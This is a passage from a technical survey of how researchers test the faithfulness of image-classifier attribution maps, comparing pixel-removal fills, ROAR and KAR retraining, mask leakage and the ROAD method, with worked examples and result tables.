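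The same calculation works for any fixed fill. Replacing pixel $i$ with a value $r_i$ lowers a linear model's output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which equals the pixel's Integrated Gradients score when the reference image is $r$. So for a linear model, the ideal map is Integrated Gradients with the fill as the reference image. This lends some support to Martino and Tschiatschek's suspicion that a blur-based version of Integrated Gradients had an advantage in their blur-based tests.

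### The husky on snow

None of the standard fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information and kept the image close to the training data. Fills that lowered the class scores more also moved images further from that data. Several fills weren't neutral either. When an image contained only the fill, the ResNet sometimes assigned a high probability to one class.

Picard and colleagues object to replacing removed pixels by inpainting. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow. When the test removes the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with snow again to match the surroundings, so the output stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. If a different map marks the dog, the inpainter may replace the dog with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues also show a case where random holes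 and structured holes lead to nearly the same inpainted picture, so two very different maps would get similar deletion scores.

They conclude that the fill should depend on the classifier but not on the image. Their own fill is an image constructed so that the classifier's last layer receives only zeros. To find it, they fix the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns sit:

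$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the classifier without its last layer. The resulting fill removed information while staying closer to the training data than standard fills of similar strength.

That result is promising, but the method partly guarantees it, because the fill is optimised in the same kind of feature space that the distance measure uses. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may miss the best solution. A whole image of this fill produces zeros, but a patch of it inside a photograph may not be neutral. Each classifier also needs its own fill, which makes scores hard to compare across classifiers.

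Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, also use inpainting, but they choose which class to paint. They remove the top 10% to 50% of patches and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill them with the classifier's second-ranked class. A map gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class, so a switch to "jigsaw puzzle" earns no credit. The credit also depends on whether the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted area or in places that already supported that class.

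Cohen and colleagues then measured how far real explanation methods scored from a random map, on a scale from 0 to 1. On AlexNet the distance was 0.69 with inpainting but only 0.07 with a mean-colour fill. On ResNet-50 it was 0.49 with inpainting, 0.43 with blur and 0.26 with deleted pixels. On a vision transformer blur did slightly better than inpainting, 0.59 to 0.57. On convolutional networks, deletion, blur and mean colour all ranked SmoothGrad first, whereas inpainting ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. FullGrad also uses gradients from inside the network. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from the damage that scattered holes cause.

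This explanation fits the results on missingness bias, but the inpainting test is also biased, because it averages every map over 16-by-16 patches. This removes little detail from a coarse map like Grad-CAM but a lot from a fine-grained one like SmoothGrad. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 is 661 of ImageNet's 1,000. In one study, 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that the test ranked first, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The prompt also doesn't fully answer the husky objection, since an inpainter that has to draw a wolf may well put it on snow.

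### A case study on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans, using a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Two methods fill the patch with a "black" or a "white" far outside the normal range of intensities, and a third uses the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all, much like dropping a token. The table gives some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows the transformer's attention through its layers, weighted by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

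| Map | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the fill. The order of the top two methods is weak evidence for this, because their confidence intervals overlap under every fill. The random map provides stronger evidence. Its score rises from 0.355 with black masking to 0.512 with attention masking, while Grad-CAM's barely changes. With black fill, nearly any map looks good, including a random one, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than chance.

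The choice of class also matters. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, whereas a raw attention map is the same for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, while last-layer attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using a map specific to the class being explained.

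Poolpol and colleagues also note that they did not vary the size of the removed pieces or whether they tracked the probability of the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters here because the classifier's accuracy was 0.57, so the predicted and true classes differed for 43% of the test scans. The study covers one task and one network, and its numbers may not carry over to others.

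### Adapting the classifier to the fill

Researchers can also make the classifier used in the test more tolerant of the fill, rather than making the fill more natural. The most thorough way is to retrain it on images with removed pixels. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that takes less computation. The classifier is fine-tuned once on images with random parts missing, up to a maximum share of the image. The test then removes a random selection of a map's top-ranked pixels, never exceeding that share. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the maximum is 10%, and the test would normally remove half of the top 500. The cap reduces this from 250 pixels to 100, so no more of the image is missing than during fine-tuning.

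To check the method, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose correct order they knew. They replaced increasing shares of SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM maps with noise, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. They then compared each test's ranking with this order using a rank correlation, where −1 is a perfect score for MoRF.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, ordinary removal scored −0.68 for the SmoothGrad-Squared maps and +0.81 for the Grad-CAM maps. The positive score means it mostly ranked the noisier of the Grad-CAM maps as better. F-Fidelity scored −1.00 and −0.60 respectively, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was perfect for both methods. Under LeRF, every version of the test recovered the order perfectly on both datasets, so the errors occurred only when the top-ranked pixels were removed first.

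Random partial removal without fine-tuning, also included in the comparison, was perfect in three of the four cases and failed only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, with +0.20. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing less, and fine-tuning helps in the hard case. Telling a map from noisier copies of itself is easier than comparing two different explanation methods. F-Fidelity, like full retraining, also tests a changed classifier, while the map explains the original one.

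Sridhar and colleagues correct only the network's class scores. Their method, MCal, replaces the scores $z$ with $Wz + b$ and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. On medical data, MCal often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did, while filling with the mean value gave inconsistent results. If such a simple correction works, the masked scans must still produce different scores for tumours and healthy tissue, and the bias mainly shifts those scores. It is less clear that MCal would work for ImageNet, because it needs about a million parameters for 1,000 classes, compared with 12 for three, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes.

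### Tiny perturbations instead of a fill

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) use an adversarial perturbation instead of removing pixels. This is a change designed to make the classifier fail but too small for people to notice. They move each colour value up or down by one step out of 255, in the direction that the gradient indicates will lower the probability of the correct class. They then undo these changes in the order given by the attribution map and record how quickly the probability recovers.

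They compared this test with deletion and insertion on 15 combinations of three datasets and five convolutional networks. Alongside 14 explanation methods, they included two control maps, random noise and the output of the Canny edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier. Their test ranked the random map last and the edge map second to last in all 15 combinations. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two and the edge map second to last in only three. Averaged over all combinations, random noise had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.302 to 0.310.

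Nieradzik and colleagues also report that the probability rose or held steady in 97% of steps, while in the deletion test it behaved as expected in only 65%. Their rankings agreed better across the 15 combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion and 0.432 for insertion on a blurred image.

SmoothGrad came first in the new test and plain gradients second, but this ranking is suspect because the test favors maps of gradient magnitude. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to pixel value $i$, undoing the perturbation there reduces the error by roughly $|g_i|/255$. Restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first is therefore close to the best order, and a map of gradient magnitudes gives that order. The low scores of the random and edge maps show only that they don't match the gradient well, not that they are unfaithful.

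The test also shares the gradient's weakness. Where the output is flat, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable example, changing the input by 1/255 has no effect, even if setting the input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

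## Retraining the classifier after removal (ROAR)

F-Fidelity fine-tunes an existing classifier to handle missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues had earlier trained new classifiers from scratch on the altered images. They argue that without retraining, one cannot tell whether removing pixels took away information or only disrupted a classifier that was never trained on images with missing pixels. A classifier treats a fill as uninformative only if it learned to do so in training.

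### The procedure

ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, begins with a trained classifier and an explanation method. The researcher computes a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-ranked fraction of each image's pixels with the mean of each colour channel. The researcher then trains a new network of the same design from random weights on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the method's favour, because it suggests that the missing pixels held information the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

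Hooker and colleagues used the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. Because each training run produces a slightly different network, they trained five for each altered dataset and reported the mean accuracy.

Random removal shows how much retraining matters. The original network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were removed. Networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. About five sixths of the fall therefore came from the damaged images being unlike those the original network was trained on. The retrained networks' high accuracy is plausible because a random tenth of a 224-by-224 image has about as many pixels as a 71-by-71 thumbnail, spread over the whole picture.

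Even the remaining 13 points may overstate the loss of information. No altered version of ImageNet gave an accuracy above 74%, not even those missing only the 10% of pixels that a method ranked lowest. Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the training set-up.

### The sixteen-feature test

To check ROAR where they knew the answer, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label:

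$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and the label is 1 if the random number $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The numbers $a_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed for the whole dataset. Only $a_1$ to $a_4$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$. All 16 features contain the much larger disturbance $\eta$ and a little noise $\epsilon$. The classifier is a linear model fitted by least squares.

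The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones, which showed that the ranking was bad.

A smaller example shows why. Take three features, $x_1 = 0.1z + \eta$, $x_2 = 0.2z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, each with a little added noise. Least squares gives $5x_2 - 5x_3$, which cancels $\eta$ and leaves $z$. Setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output to $z + 5\eta$, and accuracy drops from nearly 100% to about 56%. Retraining the model gives $10x_2 - 10x_1$, which restores almost all of the lost accuracy.

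But the original model depended on $x_3$ and gave $x_1$ no weight, so a faithful map of that model would mark $x_3$ as important. ROAR shows only that the ranking is a poor guide to which features carry information about the label, and these can differ from the features the classifier used.

### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

Keep And Retrain (KAR) keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and trains new networks, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. ROAR is MoRF removal with retraining, and KAR is LeRF removal with retraining. The two tests are the same for a random ranking, and their ImageNet results agree closely, with 63.60% accuracy after keeping a random 10% of pixels and 63.53% after removing a random 90%.

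Hooker and colleagues found that KAR separated explanation methods poorly, and concluded that choosing which pixels to keep is easier than choosing the pixels whose removal does the most damage. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) defend KAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They argue that well-founded methods score poorly on ROAR because of how it treats negative attribution scores.

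Suppose a pointed muzzle is visible in 20 of 100 dog photographs and 80 of 100 fox photographs. The classifier treats it as evidence for "fox", so a map explaining each picture's own class gives the muzzle a positive score in fox pictures and a negative one in dog pictures. ROAR then erases the foxes' muzzles and leaves the dogs'. In the altered dataset, a pointed muzzle always means "dog", and the new network learns this. Ranking pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, avoids this problem. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, squaring the scores alone raised the basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random.

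Cai and colleagues also think the original comparison was unfair to KAR because it mixed signed maps with squared ones, which suffer less from this problem. They think this made ROAR look more discriminating than it was. They ran their own experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks retrained with a tenth of the pixels remaining, after Integrated Gradients was used to rank the pixels.

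| Dataset | Random tenth | Lowest-ranked tenth (ROAR) | Highest-ranked tenth (KAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Under KAR, Integrated Gradients beat random selection and the other two methods on every dataset, as its theory predicts. Cai and colleagues take this agreement as support for KAR. This argument is weak because a test chosen for confirming a theory can't also be evidence for it. The first two rows are also odd, because keeping the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest worked far better than keeping random ones. Negative scores and the positions of the holes may each explain part of this.

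### Holes as clues

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, warned that retraining gives a network new cues, such as the positions of the removed pixels. If a map marks wings on birds and wheels on cars, the areas filled in after removal have the shapes of wings and wheels. The retrained network can learn to recognise those shapes and so remain accurate even though the wings and wheels are gone. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the accuracy then does not measure how much information the removal destroyed.

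Text classifiers have a similar problem. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, describe a test that masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it is strong evidence, but leaves it in positive ones. The word's presence then reveals that a review is positive. In one of their tests, accuracy rose slightly as they masked more words, which removing information alone can't explain. They argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. A ranking of methods can still be wrong, because some leak more than others.

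One remedy is to train on randomly masked images, so that the classifier doesn't learn to associate the shapes of the holes with classes. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* describes a variant called Eval-X, which trains a substitute classifier on images with each pixel masked with a probability of 50%. The same trained classifier can be used to evaluate every explanation method.

### The retrained network is a different network

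The most basic objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that retraining can make a network use parts of the image it had ignored. If we remove the pixels that a correct map of the ear classifier marks as important, every cat loses its ears and the new network learns to recognise cats by their tails. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

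Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels were uninformative and the low score is correct, or other pixels carry the same information.

The first case is less reliable than it sounds. A map that covers the whole cat would lower accuracy more than the correct map does, even though the original classifier never used the body. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the classifier. In the paper's example, an image has two pixels. The first equals the label and the second is noise. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score, whatever the classifier does.

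Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing what to remove without using the classifier. Accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 5.33% when they removed one random rectangle. The pixels that remain around scattered holes reveal roughly what was there, which isn't the case for a solid block.

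Song and colleagues then smoothed the attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which can't add information about the classifier. The ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some of the differences were small. Before smoothing, the smoothness of the removed areas accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is only a correlation, and smooth maps may also be better maps, but the filtering experiment shows that smoothness alone can improve the score. Song and colleagues advise reporting smoothness alongside the score.

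### Redundant features

If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that measurements at many removal levels should show a sudden drop when the last copy is removed. They make an exception for classifiers that don't use some of their inputs, such as the rule "A or D" when features are redundant. For these classifiers, a random ranking can beat the best one unless the researcher recomputes the maps after every retraining. Their experiments were too large for that, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the output.

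Cai and colleagues note that standard training doesn't guarantee that a network uses every relevant feature. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the maps after each round, a version they call Recursive ROAR. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "liked", and the classifier relies on "great". Plain ROAR masks "great" and may leave "liked" in place for many more steps. Recursive ROAR trains a new classifier without "great", recomputes the map, and masks "liked" next because the new classifier relies on it.

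Madsen and colleagues reran the 16-feature test with the linear model's weights as the map. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order, while plain ROAR did worse. On health records used to detect diabetes, only the recursive version showed that gradients found important words better than chance. They conclude that failing to beat random removal under plain ROAR is inconclusive. This weakens the original paper's best-known finding, that many popular methods do no better than random. But the recursive test moves even further from the original classifier, since each round explains a newly retrained classifier.

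### One score at a high price

ROAR produces one accuracy for an explanation method on a whole dataset. It can't show whether the map for a particular photograph is good, which is often what a user wants to know. Madsen and colleagues point out that it also can't assess a particular trained network and only shows what to expect from networks of that design.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets from 18 rankings, five removal levels, three original datasets and both ROAR and KAR. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Retraining also requires an attribution map for every training image. Their combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients needs 375 gradient computations per image, or about 480 million for the ImageNet training set. They accept this computation because retraining separates the effect of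 lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers have applied such tests only at small scale because of the computation required, but still count them among the more defensible measures of faithfulness.

Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping the original network and fine-tuning only its last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the training time. This is about 100 times faster than KAR. Changing only the last layer keeps the network closer to the classifier the map explains, but it also limits how well the network can adapt to the missing pixels. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, their ResNet-50 reached only 13% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.53% after full retraining in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the original problem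 remains.

### Comparing the two ends of the ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combine the two retraining tests in a measure called DiffROAR. It is the accuracy of a network trained on only the top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy of one trained on only the bottom-ranked pixels. As with the combined LeRF and MoRF score, the expected score for a random ranking is zero. A negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful. Using the table above, Integrated Gradients scores 2.0 points on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL-10. These scores are much lower than the 20 points it gets on each of the first two datasets when KAR is compared with random removal. The subtraction cancels clues from the holes only if both sets of holes reveal the same amount of information.

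Shah and colleagues still consider the lack of known correct answers a key weakness of retraining tests, so they built a dataset in which each image contains a digit and a meaningless patch, one above the other in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both, which supports their finding from DiffROAR that large gradients don't reliably mark useful pixels. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations highlighted only the digit.

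Plain ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the top half of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, as ranked by its own method, cut the accuracy of retrained networks to about 30%, lower than any rival method did. Cai and colleagues' networks still reached 63% on CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels removed. The paper concludes that its method is the most accurate at identifying the features essential to the model's decisions. The low accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels held information about the class, but a map that removed solid blocks could lower accuracy about as much without reflecting how the classifier makes decisions.

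## Removal without retraining (ROAD)

In ROAR, the holes left by removed pixels can reveal the class to the retrained network, and the retraining takes a lot of computation. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trace the first problem to fills that a network can recognise. They designed a fill that is harder to detect and found that, with it, skipping the retraining had little effect on how explanation methods ranked. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), runs the original classifier on images with this fill in place of the removed pixels.

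### How holes reveal the class

Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right side of an image. A reasonable map marks the object, so MoRF removal blanks out an area on the left for one class and on the right for the other. If the fill is plain grey, a retrained network can keep 100% accuracy by finding the grey area, with the object completely gone. The map then gets the worst possible ROAR score even though it marked the correct pixels. This problem is called mask leakage because the *mask*, the pattern of removed and remaining pixels, carries information about the class whatever the remaining pixels contain.

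Under LeRF, a leak has the opposite effect on the score. For example, a map could ignore the picture and start removal at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network can learn this rule and reach perfect accuracy, which is the best possible LeRF score. Madsen and colleagues' argument that leaks can only make a method look worse therefore applies to MoRF but not to LeRF. If some methods leak much more than others, the leakiest will tend to rank last under MoRF and first under LeRF.

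### The information identity

Rong and colleagues use information theory to separate the leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Suppose half the images in a dataset show cats and half show dogs. Before seeing an image, a person's uncertainty about its class is one bit, as for a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between image and class is how much seeing the image reduces this uncertainty on average. It is one bit if the class can always be determined from the image, and zero if seeing the image never helps.

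Mutual information limits how accurate a classifier can be. With two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and 89%. It is 75% if half of the images identify the class with certainty and the rest give no information about it, and 89% if every image leaves the same amount of doubt. Rong and colleagues therefore use mutual information as a stand-in for the retrained network's accuracy.

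Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. There are two ways to add up what the image and the mask together reveal about the class:

$$I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M)$$

The left side starts with the altered image and adds whatever the mask reveals to someone who has already seen that image. The right side starts with the mask and adds the image. Moving one term across gives the identity:

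$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome determines how accurate the retrained network can be. Rong and colleagues want the outcome to equal the feature information, so the mitigator must cancel the mask information.

A recognisable fill prevents this. If every removed pixel has a value that no real pixel has, the altered image reveals the mask. Learning the mask separately then adds no information, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the outcome. In the left-or-right example, with equally common classes and an uninformative background, the mask information is one bit and the feature information is zero. With grey fill, the outcome is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, or 100% accuracy. With a perfectly undetectable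 fill, the altered image is an empty scene, so the mitigator is one bit, the outcome is zero, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

A second identity shows how much hiding the mask can help:

$$I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x') = I(x';M) - I(x';M\mid C)$$

The left side is the leak, the part of the mask information that the mitigator does not cancel. The last term can't be negative, so the leak is never larger than $I(x';M)$, the information that the altered image gives about the mask. The fill should make $I(x';M)$ as small as possible.

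It can't always be zero. If the object casts a shadow that the map leaves in place, the remaining pixels reveal the side, and a retrained network's high accuracy is legitimate. But the feature information is still zero, because the shadow adds nothing once the mask is known. The identity attributes the whole bit to the mask, even if the fill is undetectable. "Feature information" therefore covers only the information that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which can be less than they contain. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that a mask and an altered image must share some information if both depend on the class.

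### Classifying images by their masks

To measure the leak in practice, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They computed maps with eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each on its own and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any of the photographs' pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images and 10% for guessing.

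High mask information does no harm if the altered image hides the mask. To test whether it does, the ROAD paper trained a small network with three convolutional layers to classify each pixel as original or filled in. When the fill was the mean colour, the network made almost no mistakes. The mitigator was therefore close to zero while the mask information was high, which is the worst combination.

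The 80% could come from at least two sources. A map that follows the outline of a horse reveals the class as a silhouette does, and an outline drawn without the classifier would do the same. The map's pattern may also encode the classifier's answer, because the map depends on the classifier's computation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which introduced Eval-X, had found this second kind of leak in explanation methods that are themselves trained networks. The mask experiment doesn't separate the two, but either would distort a ROAR score.

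### Noisy linear imputation

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) is 0.89, and for diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. Rong and colleagues therefore replace each removed pixel with a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

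The direct neighbours get twice the weight of the diagonal ones because a diagonal neighbour is two steps away on the pixel grid. The weights must add up to one, so each direct neighbour gets 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour gets 1/12.

If all eight neighbours are still present, the formula gives the value directly. If some are missing too, their values are unknown as well, so the program writes one equation per removed pixel and solves all of them together. For example, take a patch with three identical rows of four pixels, and remove the two middle ones, $a$ and $b$:

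| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | $a$ | $b$ | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The direct neighbours of $a$ are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and $b$, and its diagonal neighbours are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Doing the same for $b$ gives two equations:

$$a = \frac{2.1 + b}{6} + \frac{2.4}{12} = 0.55 + \frac{b}{6}, \qquad b = \frac{0.6 + a}{6} + \frac{1.2}{12} = 0.2 + \frac{a}{6}$$

The solution is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, which matches the pattern of the columns exactly. The fill restores any evenly changing shade, because each pixel in such a shade equals the weighted mean of its neighbours.

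If the two removed pixels had formed a black spot, both with value 0, the fill would still give 0.6 and 0.3, and the spot would disappear. The fill deletes only what the surrounding pixels don't predict, so it removes more from sharp detail, including edges, than from smooth areas. If the classifier relies on a smooth area such as an even blue sky, the fill puts the same blue back, so Picard and colleagues' husky objection to inpainting also applies here.

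Real images produce much larger systems. Removing 90% of a 224-by-224 image leaves about 45,000 unknowns per colour channel. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so the system is sparse (almost all of its coefficients are zero), and standard software solves it quickly. At the image border, Leemann's (2022) code leaves out the missing neighbours and rescales the other weights. For a corner pixel, the weights are 2/5 for each direct neighbour and 1/5 for the one diagonal neighbour.

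The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each filled pixel. Without noise, every filled pixel would be an exact weighted mean of its neighbours, and a retrained network could learn to detect that.

Rong and colleagues repeated the detection test and found that their small network had much more trouble telling filled pixels from original ones. But this test removed pixels at random, so most of them still had intact neighbours. Explanation methods often remove solid areas, and the fill turns the inside of such an area into a smooth blur with some grain, which is probably easier to detect. The paper's sample images do become blurrier as more pixels are removed.

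### What the new fill changed

Before testing all eight methods, Rong and colleagues used retraining to compare four versions of Integrated Gradients. With mean-colour fill, the SmoothGrad version came last under MoRF and first under LeRF. This is what one would expect from mask leakage, since its masks were the ones that allowed almost 80% accuracy. With the linear fill, all four versions ranked the same under MoRF and LeRF, with the SmoothGrad version first.

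They computed rank correlations across all eight methods, where 1 means that two tests rank the methods identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. They also ran the tests on Food-101, which has larger photographs, and trained over 1,000 networks for it.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
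| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support skipping the retraining, because with the linear fill, retraining makes little difference to the ranking on either dataset. This doesn't show that the ranking is correct, since a retrained network can be a poor guide to what the original network used. But ROAD at least tests the classifier that the maps are meant to explain.

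The evidence that ROAD makes MoRF and LeRF agree is weaker. Without retraining, as in ROAD, agreement rose from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 on Food-101. Rong and colleagues call the Food-101 result a slight decrease and point out that the curves there are very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means ROAD couldn't reliably rank these methods on the larger photographs. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

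Mask leakage also probably does not explain the improvement on CIFAR-10 without retraining. The original classifier never trained on images with holes, so it could not learn which hole shapes go with which class. It may mistake a grey silhouette of a bird for a bird, but a simpler explanation is that the linear fill disturbs it less.

Another result in the paper's appendix also suggests that detectable masks were not the main cause of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. Rong and colleagues also filled the holes with a generative network, GAIN, and this fill was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. It should therefore have produced the best agreement if detectable masks were the main cause, but agreement was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. However, GAIN painted new patterns on a dog's body and left artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing, which may have affected the rankings.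 Rong and colleagues recommend the linear fill partly because of these problems and partly because it needs no training.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 under MoRF. They show how far the linear fill solves the problem of unfamiliar images.

| Share removed | Mean colour, retrained | Mean colour, original | Linear, retrained | Linear, original |
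|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9 | 44.1 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 14.7 | 67.5 | 45.6 |
| 90% | 65.2 | 10.9 | 60.4 | 24.6 |

With mean-colour fill, removing half of each image instead of a tenth didn't lower the retrained network's accuracy, which is hard to explain without leakage. The linear fill lowered accuracy at every removal level.

At 10% removal, the original classifier was 31 points behind the retrained one with mean-colour fill but only 2 points behind with linear fill. So for small removals, linear fill nearly eliminates the need for retraining. At 90%, the gap is still 36 points. Part of this gap may arise because the retrained network learned to use other features, but part is probably because the original classifier has never seen such images. The early part of a ROAD curve is therefore easier to interpret than the end.

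### Run time

Evaluating Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD, about 0.9% of the time, on the same machine with a single graphics card and eight processor cores. The paper's text gives 0.7%, which matches a comparison with the 4,686 seconds needed for retraining on linearly filled images. Mean-colour filling without retraining took 18 seconds, so solving the equations for the linear fill accounts for roughly half of ROAD's run time. ROAD also doesn't need attribution maps for the training images.

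### Software versions

Many researchers run ROAD from software libraries, whose implementations differ from the paper's. pytorch-grad-cam uses an adapted version of Leemann's code, and Quantus, a library of tests for explanation methods, has its own version based on the same code.

| | Paper | pytorch-grad-cam | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Orders | MoRF and LeRF | MoRF, LeRF and combined | MoRF only |
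| Quantity measured | Accuracy | Output for a chosen class | Accuracy |
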